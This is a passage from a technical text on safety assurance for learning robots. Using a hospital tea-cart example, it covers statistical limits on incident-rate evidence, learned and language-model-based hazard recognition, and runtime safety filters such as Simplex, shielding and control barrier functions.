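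Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, had a four-legged robot learn in real forests, using only its onboard computer. Learning improved how the robot did its task, but the boundary of its safe set was fixed beforehand, and a component that does not learn took over whenever the robot left that set. This is a more cautious division of responsibility than the one Fisac and colleagues chose nine years earlier.

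All these guarantees depend on the intervals being right, and 95% is a weak standard for safety. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that bounds on human movement should fail with a probability below 10⁻⁸, whereas almost all existing work considered 10⁻³ or more. Using recorded and synthetic driving data, they found that learned models either assumed the wrong distribution or needed infeasible amounts of data to reach such low probabilities. Widening the interval does not solve this. Under a normal distribution, 10⁻⁸ corresponds to about 5.7 standard deviations, but few data sets can show whether the distribution is still normal that far out. In the cart example, an interval that wide would also extend below zero before the first stop, so the cart could not drive at all.

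### Why relaxing a limit needs more evidence than tightening it

Suppose the cart has had no incidents and its software is to decide whether it may drive faster. If the true probability of an incident is p per run, the chance of n independent runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound is therefore 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. If a run is an encounter with a person and the cart has 100 of them a day, that is 82 years.

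*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in this classical sense means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

Evidence against a low incident rate accumulates much faster than evidence for it. If the designers' claim of one incident per million runs were correct, the chance of an incident within the first 1,000 runs would be only about 0.1%, so an incident that early is a strong reason to slow down. Completing 1,000 runs without an incident is almost no reason to speed up. Slowing down needlessly also does far less harm than speeding up wrongly.

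A sensible update rule would let the cart tighten a limit immediately after a few observations, but relax it only after a preset amount of evidence and never beyond a ceiling set at design time. Designers have to specify which hazard each tightening addresses, because reducing one hazard can increase another, as when harder braking spills more tea.

The cart needs much less evidence to relax a limit when the change depends on a physical quantity it can measure directly. Once the floor has dried, a few dozen stops may be enough to show that the cart brakes at 1.0 m/s² again, and the designers have already established that a speed of 1.0 m/s is acceptable at that braking rate. The cart needs the three million runs when the incident rate itself has to justify the new setting.

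### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of test runs needed, but with few or no incidents, the choice of prior can decide the result. A flat prior and Jeffreys' prior are both standard ways to represent a lack of prior knowledge, and many people would choose between them for mathematical convenience. Yet reaching 95% confidence that the incident rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs with a flat prior and about 1.9 million with Jeffreys' prior, a reduction of about a third.

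Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence before operation that the incident rate is at most ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support for the claim that the rate is at most p, and Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its weight on just two values. With no incidents, one value is ε and the other lies just above p. If θ is the initial confidence, the confidence after n clean runs is at least

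θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The saving depends heavily on θ, the initial confidence. For p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁸, reaching 95% confidence takes about 755,000 clean runs when θ is 90%, 1.6 million when it is 80%, and 2.97 million when it is 50%, which is almost the classical figure. The same formula applies to road deaths. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a vehicle causes fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. With 90% initial confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than that, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough.

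This only partly answers the 3/n problem, because the initial confidence still needs a source. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The cart's fallback, a plain stop, could play that role.

A single failure can undo the confidence gained from failure-free operation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. They calculate how many further failure-free decisions would restore 95% confidence after one failure. In one illustrative case, with about 9 × 10¹¹ failure-free decisions before the failure, around 10¹³ more are needed if the assessor takes account of the type of failure.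 An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred gets a number a thousand times smaller, which is dangerously optimistic. If the earlier evidence leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never makes this kind of error, then in the worst case the error proves that the monitor is bad, and no amount of failure-free operation restores confidence.

Both the classical and the conservative calculations normally assume that runs are independent. A thousand passes along one dry corridor are not independent, because the same easy conditions persist. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rose with the number of clean decisions and eventually fell towards zero. Even a bad monitor can produce a long clean record if conditions stay easy.

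### Data gathered under a limit

Suppose the designers limit the cart to 0.5 m/s on one ward, where it passes 1,000 people without a collision. By the 3/n rule, the collision probability at that speed is below about 0.3% per encounter. The probability might be 2% at 1.0 m/s, but the record would be the same because the cart never went that fast. The clean record therefore doesn't justify raising the limit, since the limit itself may have prevented collisions.

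Individual interventions cause the same problem. Salako and Muhammad point out that when the cart brakes for someone, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Finding out requires reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, using data logged before it. The reconstruction depends on a model of how the person would have moved, so it can be wrong, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not include that uncertainty. Fisac and colleagues encountered a related difficulty in a flight that began with an untrained learning controller. The safety controller kept interrupting, and the data from those moments contained little information about how the learning controller's own commands would have worked. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller could keep control for longer stretches and learn faster.

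Limits can also keep errors from being corrected. If a few bad stops lead the cart to avoid a ward, it collects no more data on stops there, so an estimate that is too low may never be corrected. If the estimate is too high, the cart keeps driving on that floor and new data can correct it, but possibly only after an overrun.

The cart can gather some of the missing data safely. It could practise stops from 1.0 m/s at night in a closed corridor, which would measure its braking distance but not how patients react to a faster cart. A new component can run in shadow mode, where its decisions are logged but do not control anything. A third option, suggested by Berkenkamp and colleagues' approach of expanding the safe region from its edge, is to raise the speed limit from 0.5 to 0.55 m/s and observe the results. Small steps work well for braking, which changes smoothly with speed. They work less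 reliably for people, who may ignore a slow cart but freeze in front of a slightly faster one.

### When conditions change

More data can make a cart's estimate of its braking deceleration slower to adjust to a change. Suppose a cart has logged 1,000 stops at 1.0 m/s² when the hospital switches to a floor polish that cuts the deceleration to 0.5 m/s². After 50 stops on the polished floor, the average over the whole log is still 0.98 m/s², so the cart drives at 0.99 m/s and needs 1.48 m to stop. An average over only the last 50 stops would give the correct value of 0.5 m/s².

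Several of the methods above have this weakness. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates never discount old observations and can become overconfident if performance drifts. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' theoretical analysis, each new confidence interval can only narrow the earlier ones, so an action once classified as safe stays classified as safe. That is sound for a pendulum with constant mass and friction, but would be dangerous on a floor whose friction changes when someone polishes it. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that measurements far apart in time have less influence on each other.

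However, if a cart keeps only its last 50 encounters, its data can never show that the incident rate is below 6%, by the rule of three (3/50 = 0.06). Braking estimates need a short memory because floors change, but estimating rare incidents requires a very long record.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to keep part of the old evidence when a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In the paper's numerical example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones. Combined with 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter scenarios raised the worst-case confidence in a failure probability below one in a thousand from 84%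 to 90%. More winter driving would have added little.

Earlier experience counts for much less in the new conditions, even though they are easier. A cart going from a dry summer into a wet winter would have much less reason to assume that the new conditions are no worse, so it would have to rebuild most of its record. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same, but a cart that re-estimates its hazards is changing too.

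## Predicting harm and recognising hazards that were not listed

A cart that re-estimates its hazards learns from events, including accidents. It can avoid some accidents by predicting what an action would do before taking it. But a prediction helps only if the cart can recognise the predicted outcome as harmful, so handling hazards that nobody listed requires further steps.

### Simulating an action before taking it

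The machine proposes several actions, simulates each with an internal model, evaluates the predicted outcomes and carries out the best acceptable one. It repeats this loop several times a second as the situation changes.

Suppose the cart is carrying hot tea at 1.0 m/s when someone steps into its path and stands still. As before, the brakes act after 0.5 s and braking harder than 0.6 m/s² spills the tea. The simulation would give these results:

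| Distance to the person | Proposed action | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | Keep going | Collision at 1.0 m/s |
| 1.2 m | Brake at 0.6 m/s² | Collision at 0.4 m/s |
| 1.2 m | Brake at 1.0 m/s² | Stops after 1.0 m, tea spills |
| 1.5 m | Brake at 0.6 m/s² | Stops after 1.33 m, no spill |

As with the bow-tie, if the hazard model contains only collisions, the hard stop in the third row would get a perfect score, even though the simulation is accurate.

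Winfield, who objected to certifying machines that learn, built robots with internal models of this kind. In experiments he published with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu in 2014, a small robot simulated its own next moves and those of a second robot, which stood in for a person. When the simulation showed the "person" heading into danger, the robot moved to intercept it. With two "people" in danger at once, it sometimes switched between them for so long that it saved neither. A machine that makes a new decision in every cycle therefore also needs a rule for sticking with a decision.

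### States from which harm is unavoidable

A simulation that looks two seconds ahead can approve an action that leaves no way out in the third second. Reachability analysis avoids this by working backward from the harm. Engineers define a failure set, which contains the states in which harm has occurred, and a margin ℓ(s) that is negative inside this set and positive outside it. The value of a state s is then

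V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have from that state onward if it always acts as well as possible. If V(s) is negative, even the best actions end in failure. The states with negative values form the unsafe set, which includes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

For the cart, the margin is the distance x to the person, and the best action is to brake hard. At 1.0 m/s the value is therefore x − 1.0 m. At 0.9 m from the person the value is −0.1 m, so the cart can no longer avoid a collision, although it has not yet touched anyone. If a spill also counts as a failure, the cart can brake at only 0.6 m/s², and the value drops to x − 1.33 m. The cart then has to react a third of a metre earlier, in states that the model previously classified as safe.

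Fisac and colleagues used this calculation to find the quadrotor's safe set described in the previous section, with the added assumption that the disturbance is always the most harmful one within the learned interval.

The exact calculation needs a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the cart's distance and speed require 10,000 grid points, but six variables would require a trillion. Engineers cannot apply the exact calculation to a camera image because it contains tens of thousands of pixels, and each pixel is a variable.

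### Learning to predict a spill from images

It is difficult to write a formula for when tea will leave a cup on a moving cart, but easy to recognise a spill in a photograph. The latent safety filter that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, developed makes use of this difference. It is built in three steps:

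- A world model learns from recorded camera images and robot actions. It compresses each image into a set of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action would change them.
- People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns from these labels to give such states a negative margin.
- Software learns an approximate value function by trying out actions inside the world model, so the real robot does not have to fail again.

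During operation, the filter predicts the state that would follow a proposed action. If that state's value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the one it estimates to be safest.

The team first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, because they could compute the correct answer for that task. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its safety actions kept the car clear of the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where this was possible. A learned filter with access to the car's exact position succeeded from 246.

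In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one sequence, the value function was already negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, whereas the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. A competing filter with a strict risk threshold let blocks fall in a similar share of runs (22%) but left the task unfinished in 70%.

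The team then had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles, deliberately using a controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the share of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15. In all but one of the remaining spills, less than 5% of the bag's contents fell out. The same filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upward but let the operator lift it by the open end.

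These results show that a machine can predict a kind of harm that nobody can describe in equations, but not that it can discover one. The training data included 150 demonstrations in which sweets spilled, and people labelled the failures by hand. Nakamura and colleagues state that any assurance applies only with respect to this training data. For the cart, someone would have to decide before release that spills matter and record enough of them.

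### Noticing that something is wrong

To add a hazard to the model, the machine or a person must first notice something unusual. Mujumdar, Mohalik and Badrinath (2018), in *Antifragility for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, proposed an early design for robots that plan sequences of actions. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the robot is in the state the action requires. If it is not, the software records the expected and actual states as a hazard. The planner then looks for plans that avoid the expected state or still reach the goal from the actual one, and it can activate capabilities the robot had not been using. The case study is a wheeled robot that encounters an oil spill.

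This design describes every state by a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. If the cart's list doesn't include whether the cups are full, the monitor cannot detect a spill. A scale under the tray would show that 200 g had disappeared during a hard stop, but only if the designers had fitted one. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a hot glass that looks almost the same as a cold one. The sensors chosen before release therefore limit which hazards a machine can notice later.

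A system also cannot identify the harm from a recorded mismatch alone. A record that the tray became lighter during braking could mean that tea scalded a patient or that a biscuit fell off. To distinguish between these, the system needs general knowledge about tea, biscuits and patients, which recent systems take from language models and people.

### A stepladder in the corridor

Suppose an electrician is standing on a stepladder in the hospital corridor, and the cart's designers did not include ladders in the hazard model. Ordinary obstacle avoidance would let the cart pass a few centimetres from the ladder's legs. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that could handle most of what the cart needs to do next. It needs no map or site-specific rules.

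In CORE, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, examines camera images continuously rather than waiting for an unexpected event. It names the objects that matter for safety and combines each with one of four relations: "on", "near", "around" or "between". For the ladder, it might produce the rules that the area around the ladder is unsafe and that the floor is safe to drive on.

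Another model then finds the pixels that belong to the ladder, and the software enlarges their outline to cover the surrounding area. Using depth measurements, the software maps the safe and unsafe pixels onto a floor grid with cells 20 cm wide. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points recorded in it are safe.

The software turns the grid into a constraint by calculating h, the robot's distance to the edge of the safe area. It then enforces

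dh/dt ≥ −0.25·h

with distances in metres and time in seconds. A robot 2 m from the edge may approach it at up to 0.5 m/s, a robot 1 m away at up to 0.25 m/s, and a robot at the edge not at all. A function used in this way is called a control barrier function. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the software chooses the one closest to what the robot's ordinary controller wanted.

This rule would keep the tea from spilling, because the cart would start slowing down 4 m from the edge of the ladder's danger zone and its deceleration would never exceed 0.25 m/s², well below the 0.6 m/s² that causes a spill. But the vision-language model takes about 4.1 s to process each image, and at full speed the cart travels 4.1 m in that time. The camera would therefore have to capture the ladder while the cart is still more than 8 m from that edge.

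### What CORE's trials found

Ravichandran and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the ordinary controller tried to drive into an area that was unsafe for reasons other than obstacles, such as a zone behind a line of traffic cones. The comparison included versions with rules written in advance:

| Source of the safety rules | Unsafe tasks handled correctly | Safe tasks completed |
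|---|---|---|
| CORE, from camera images | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Correct rules for the site, given in advance | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General rules, written in advance by a language model | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Rules written in advance worked very well when their author knew the site and badly when they had to cover any site. This supports recognising hazards at run time as a substitute for knowing the site, but it does not show that run-time rules are better than a good analysis of a known site.

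In two of the simulated failures, the vision-language model missed a hazard at the crucial moment. It named the hazard in later images, but too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour.

The team also ran 30 trials with a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot in a laboratory containing people, desks and hazard signs. The robot succeeded in 13 of 15 unsafe tasks and 13 of 15 safe ones. In one failure, the model produced an overly strict rule that blocked a safe route. In the other three, the software misidentified objects or put the constraint in the wrong place. The robot never broke a constraint that was correct and in the right place.

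A theoretical analysis of CORE guarantees that 90% of journeys will be safe if its assumptions about detection hold. This guarantee is useful for comparing designs, but a hospital could not accept one unsafe journey in ten.

### Hazards that people describe or show

Some constraints depend on what a particular person wants, and no general model can infer them reliably. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets a person add such a constraint by telling the robot, for example, "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model draws a box around the described object in the camera image, and the software projects the box onto the floor and adds it to the failure set.

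The software then has to recalculate the value function. Since one new box usually changes only part of the floor plan, it starts from the old values. In one simulated study the update still took 3 s, and a cart at 1.0 m/s would travel 3 m in that time. If the instruction came too late, the robot entered the forbidden area, and the filter then steered it out as quickly as possible.

On a real wheeled robot, the planner without language feedback cut through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 s. With the updated safety filter, the robot went around the tape and took 26.2 s. The language information was not enough on its own, since a planner that received the same information but had no safety filter to enforce the constraint hit a physical obstacle.

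The wording of the instruction also affected the size of the forbidden area. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the correct size, while "exercise station" produced one about four times too large, which covered most of the room. A nurse who tells the cart to "be careful around the beds" might accidentally bar it from the whole ward.

An image can describe the outcome to avoid more precisely. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) extends latent safety filters so that a user can supply such an image. The filter compares predicted states with the image and intervenes before they become too similar. It uses a separately trained measure of similarity because the world model's own numbers do not reliably reflect what people consider similar.

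The team set the threshold for "too similar" using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to guarantee a chosen detection rate. To detect 90% of matching failures, for example, the method picks a threshold that catches about 90% of the known matches, with a small correction for sample size. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones, and it applies to the similarity measure alone, not the learned value function.

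In the car simulation, AnySafe adapted to 50 constraint images. Its fallback actions kept the car safe for 92.4% of the tested starting points, compared with 90.8% for a filter built for one fixed constraint. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the team replayed 30 movements that would have brought the objects close to a forbidden region. With AnySafe active, the objects came closer than allowed less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also recognised a forbidden region between two earlier ones that three fixed filters all missed.

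The method assumes that the constraint image shows an outcome that appears in the world model's training data. At run time, the user can choose which of these outcomes counts as harm but cannot add new ones. If no training image shows tea on the floor, the cart cannot reliably predict which actions would put it there.

### A cup of water and a dry sponge

An object can be dangerous or safe depending on what the robot is carrying. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that treats carrying a cup of water differently from carrying a dry sponge. The filter makes a three-dimensional map of the labelled objects in a scene and queries a language model about each one paired with the object in the robot's hand.

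For a cup of water near a laptop, the model's answers produce three kinds of constraint. The hand must not move above the laptop, it must approach that area slowly, and it should not rotate the cup. The first two are strict limits, but the third is a penalty that the software weighs against following the original command. This keeps the calculation solvable but does not guarantee that the cup stays upright. None of the three constraints applies to a dry sponge.

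In teleoperated tests with a stack of books on the table, a filter that accounted only for collisions let the robot violate constraints during 65% of the time it carried the cup. With the semantic constraints, there were no violations in this test or in the seven other combinations of scene and held object. But the team counted only violations of constraints that the language model had generated. The result therefore shows that enforcement works, but the tests did not measure whether the model had missed any hazards.

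The model's judgement can follow written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generate sets of such rules, which they call robot constitutions, and test them on ASIMOV, a large collection of safety questions about images and text. They also amend the rules automatically, which improved agreement with the benchmark for both generated and human-written constitutions.

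Amending the rules tends to make them more general. "Do not expose people to hot liquids" covers more situations than "keep the cup upright", but it leaves more for the model to interpret during operation. The benchmark tests that interpretation, but not whether a robot then moves safely. The benchmark may be just as useful before release, since some of its scenarios come from hospital injury reports. The cart's designers could learn about scalds from such reports before their own machine caused one.

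### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

In a position paper that reports no new experiments, Tsai and colleagues give an example in which recognising every object is not enough to prevent an accident. A household robot has to move a desk lamp. The lamp's cord has snagged on a glass pitcher's handle, and the pitcher stands close to the table's edge. The robot keeps its arm well away from the pitcher, but the cord pulls the pitcher to the floor.

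If the robot did not register that the cord was caught, it missed a relationship. It should look from another angle or ask the user, because a better physics model does not help a robot that doesn't know where the cord runs. If it registered that the cord was caught and pulled anyway, the error came later. It may have predicted wrongly how the pitcher would move, formed an unsuitable constraint or failed to enforce a good one. If it wrongly predicted that the pitcher would stay upright, a better view would not help.

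Tsai and colleagues propose testing for the missed relationship by changing only the route of the cord, while keeping the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. If the robot behaves the same way in both cases, it is not taking the cord into account. On the ward, the same test could compare a drip line that hangs clear of the cart with one that has caught on the cart's tray.

The paper then sets two conditions that must hold throughout a task. *Protection validity* means the active constraints still express the safety requirement in the current situation. *Protection viability* means the robot still has a way to satisfy those constraints.

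The cart can fail both. Its requirement to stop within 1.0 m was meant to keep people from getting hurt, and it does that reasonably well when the tray is empty. With hot tea on board, the cart can satisfy this constraint and still scald someone, so the constraint is no longer valid. The designers could restore validity by also limiting braking to 0.6 m/s². But if the cart is already travelling at 1.0 m/s with a person 1.2 m ahead, no action satisfies both constraints, so the protection is not viable.

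Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki which shows that a safe stop can take only slightly longer than an unsafe one. A robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s when its controller ignored the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the liquid into account, the stop took 0.87 s and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The arm was fixed in place, so the figures do not carry over to a cart, but an extra 0.14 s is a small delay if the machine reacts early enough.

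The cart therefore has to prepare for a gentle stop before anyone steps out. It can keep to the 0.83 m/s calculated earlier whenever it carries hot drinks, or limit 1.0 m/s to places where it can see that nobody could appear within 1.33 m. If it is too late for either, it has to prioritise between avoiding the person and limiting the spill. In a similar example, Tsai and colleagues put avoiding the person first.

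Adding a correct constraint at the wrong time can also cause problems. CORE's guarantee assumes that an update never suddenly classifies the robot's current position as unsafe, and adding the spill hazard while the cart is 1.2 m from a person would break that assumption. A sensible update rule would apply the new entry in planning immediately, but give the old collision constraint priority until the cart has slowed down.

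### Missed, false and invented hazards

Recognition can fail in three ways. A system can miss a real hazard, report a known hazard where there is none, or invent a hazard by treating something harmless as dangerous. In simulation, CORE produced false alarms when depth measurement errors created phantom obstacles that blocked the robot.

Brunke and colleagues measured missed and invented constraints on a test set with more than 50 real ones. They compared asking the language model for all constraints at once with asking about one pair of objects at a time. Scaled to 100 real constraints, their percentages give these numbers:

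| Method | Found | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints at once | 78 | 22 | about 190 |
| One pair at a time | 99 | 1 | about 66 |

Asking separate questions greatly reduced both kinds of error. The figures are probably optimistic, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data. Even so, two in five constraints were invented.

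That ratio may be acceptable on a kitchen table, where an invented constraint only makes the robot take a detour, but it could be worse in a hospital corridor. Suppose a cart sees 1,000 scenes a day, of which 10 contain a new hazard, and its recogniser catches 95% of the hazards but also flags 5% of the harmless scenes. It would raise about 10 correct alarms and 50 wrong ones. If staff had to confirm each alarm, they would reject five out of six and might soon reject them all without looking. If nobody had to confirm them, the cart would gradually avoid more and more of the hospital, or stop unexpectedly in front of a bed on its way to surgery.

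Wrong names can be harder to detect than missing ones. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a robot arm whose software names an object to protect, locates it and follows it as it moves. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, the language model produced the same plausible but incorrect phrase, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was as low as with the correct names, so it did not reveal the error. A log from such an episode would show an active filter and a named hazard, even though the actual hazard was unprotected.

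On a real arm, the filter still reduced contacts with the hazard from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16, although the number of completed tasks also fell, from 13 to 11. In simulated episodes where the hazard moved 30 cm, the arm disturbed it in 46% of cases without a filter, in 30% when the filter kept the hazard's original position and in 22% when it tracked the movement. But if no command satisfies the constraints, Agarwal's software has no verified fallback and carries out the original, unfiltered action.

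Missing a hazard usually does more harm than raising a false alarm, so a recogniser should lean toward false alarms. How many are tolerable depends on what the cart does in response. Many are tolerable if the cart only slows down near a ladder, but far fewer if it stops hard while carrying tea, because each stop could cause a spill.

### Lifting a constraint and deleting a hazard

When the electrician leaves, the cart should be able to use the whole corridor again. Under CORE's formula, a floor cell reopens once at least half of the points recorded in it are safe. If the cell contains 300 unsafe points, it reopens after 300 safe ones, without anyone's approval. The formula can also be too slow to close a cell. If the counts never expire, a cell with 10,000 safe points from earlier trips would stay open despite the ladder until it had more than 10,000 unsafe points.

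The method of Santos and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its update adds each new constraint to the failure set and has no step for removing one, so an area would stay closed after someone had taken down the caution tape.

Tsai and colleagues propose storing each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for it and the evidence needed to lift it. In their example, a robot has used a cloth to wipe up paint. A "cleaned" entry in the task log is not enough for the robot to use the cloth on a light-coloured chair, because someone may have interrupted the rinsing. The robot has to check the same cloth or get permission from an authorised person. For the ladder, a clear view of the empty floor would be sufficient evidence, but an image in which a bed hides the spot would not.

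Lifting the restriction around one ladder is different from deleting the rule that ladders are dangerous, because the cart can detect that a ladder has gone but not that ladders are harmless. Ladder accidents are rare, so a thousand uneventful passes are weak evidence of safety, especially if the cart kept its distance every time.

Permission to change the rule should therefore depend on who is asking. Tsai and colleagues point out that a homeowner's restriction, a guest's request, a warning label and a model's own inference may all reach a robot as language, but should not carry the same authority. A guest may ask the robot to fetch something, but may not cancel the owner's ban on entering a room. They suggest giving the robot its task and its safety requirements through separate inputs, and checking outside the model who may change the requirements. They leave open whether a trained model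 would keep the two separate when instructions conflict.

Anyone on the ward could propose a new hazard, and so could the cart's own software. The proposal could take effect at once if it only selects a response that the designers have already verified, such as a lower speed, and could expire after a day unless a trained member of staff confirms it. Only the hospital's safety officer or the manufacturer could delete a confirmed entry. The cart would sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but this arrangement would protect against both forgotten hazards and unauthorised changes.

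The systems described here produce forbidden areas, forbidden relationships between objects, or instructions to move cautiously. None of them estimates how often people will get hurt or how badly. Without those estimates, the cart can keep away from a ladder, but it cannot add the ladder to its bow-tie calculation or decide whether a detour through a crowded waiting room would be more dangerous. People would have to supply the first estimates to complete the new hazard's entry, ideally before the manufacturer sends it to other carts.

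## Limiting what the learning component can do

Some of what a machine learns about floors, people and ladders will be wrong. In most designs, therefore, a learned component proposes an action, and a separately assured component, the safety filter, approves, alters or rejects it. Nobody has to prove the learned component safe, as long as it can control the motors only through the filter.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter of this kind that saved a pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unassured component was a human, but the same arrangement works for a neural network because the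 filter does not depend on how a proposed action was chosen.

### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade control software while a system was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it on a semiconductor thin-film deposition process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). A new, unproven controller runs the system, a simpler verified controller stands ready, and a monitor switches between them. A learning controller keeps changing while it runs, so it is in effect a continuous upgrade.

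On the hospital cart, a learned driver would be the main controller and a plain stop would be the backup. In every control cycle, the monitor checks that the cart could still stop safely after the proposed action. At 0.8 m/s on a dry floor, the cart needs 0.72 m to stop. If a cycle lasts 0.1 s, the cart covers 0.08 m before the next check. With a closed door 0.80 m ahead, the monitor allows the proposed action, because exactly 0.72 m will remain. At 0.79 m, it triggers the stop, and the cart comes to rest 7 cm from the door.

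The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learning component. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the cart may alternate rapidly between driving and braking. A "latched" design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person confirming that the cart may continue.

A last-moment stop at full force can have side effects, such as spilling a drink. The developers of the F-16's collision avoidance system took such effects into account by ranking "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

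### Shielding: removing unsafe actions in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the filter, which they call a shield, before the learner starts. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and duration of events. For example, a rule might require the cart, after stopping for a person, to stay still until the space ahead has been clear for three seconds. This would protect the nurse who is still bending down when the cart receives a "resume" command.

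As in reachability analysis, software then finds the states from which the machine can avoid ever breaking a rule, whatever its surroundings do. The shield allows only actions that keep the machine in those states. It can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice after the learner makes it.

To build a shield for the cart, engineers could divide the corridor into cells of 0.5 m. From 1.0 m/s, the cart needs two free cells to stop. Suppose there are three free cells between the cart and a person. Another second at full speed would not hit the person, but it would use up two cells, and the cart could not stop within the one that remained. The shield therefore removes "full speed" from the list and leaves "half speed" and "stop".

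Engineers can use a simplified model of the hospital, but it must include every dangerous event that could happen. They must also translate the model correctly into monitoring software, which the proof tool *KeYmaera X* can do automatically. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on such monitors, which accept an action exactly when the controller in the formal model could have taken it.

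### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

CORE's rule for approaching the stepladder, dh/dt ≥ −0.25·h, was one example of a control barrier function. In general, h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter admits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, show that a machine that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition stays there. If noise or a modelling error pushes it out, α(h) becomes negative and the condition forces h to rise again.

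For cruise control, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τ·v, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v the speed and τ a minimum time gap. A gap of 1 s suits the cart on a dry floor, because up to 1.0 m/s it always stops within the distance it would cover in one second. With α(h) = h and a person standing still ahead, the condition limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ D − 2v

in metres and seconds. At 0.8 m/s with the person 2.0 m away, the cart may accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s². At 1.2 m it must brake at 0.4 m/s² or more. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the learned driver's proposal, so it changes nothing if the driver is already braking at 0.5 m/s². (This example leaves out the brake delay, which a real filter would have to include.)

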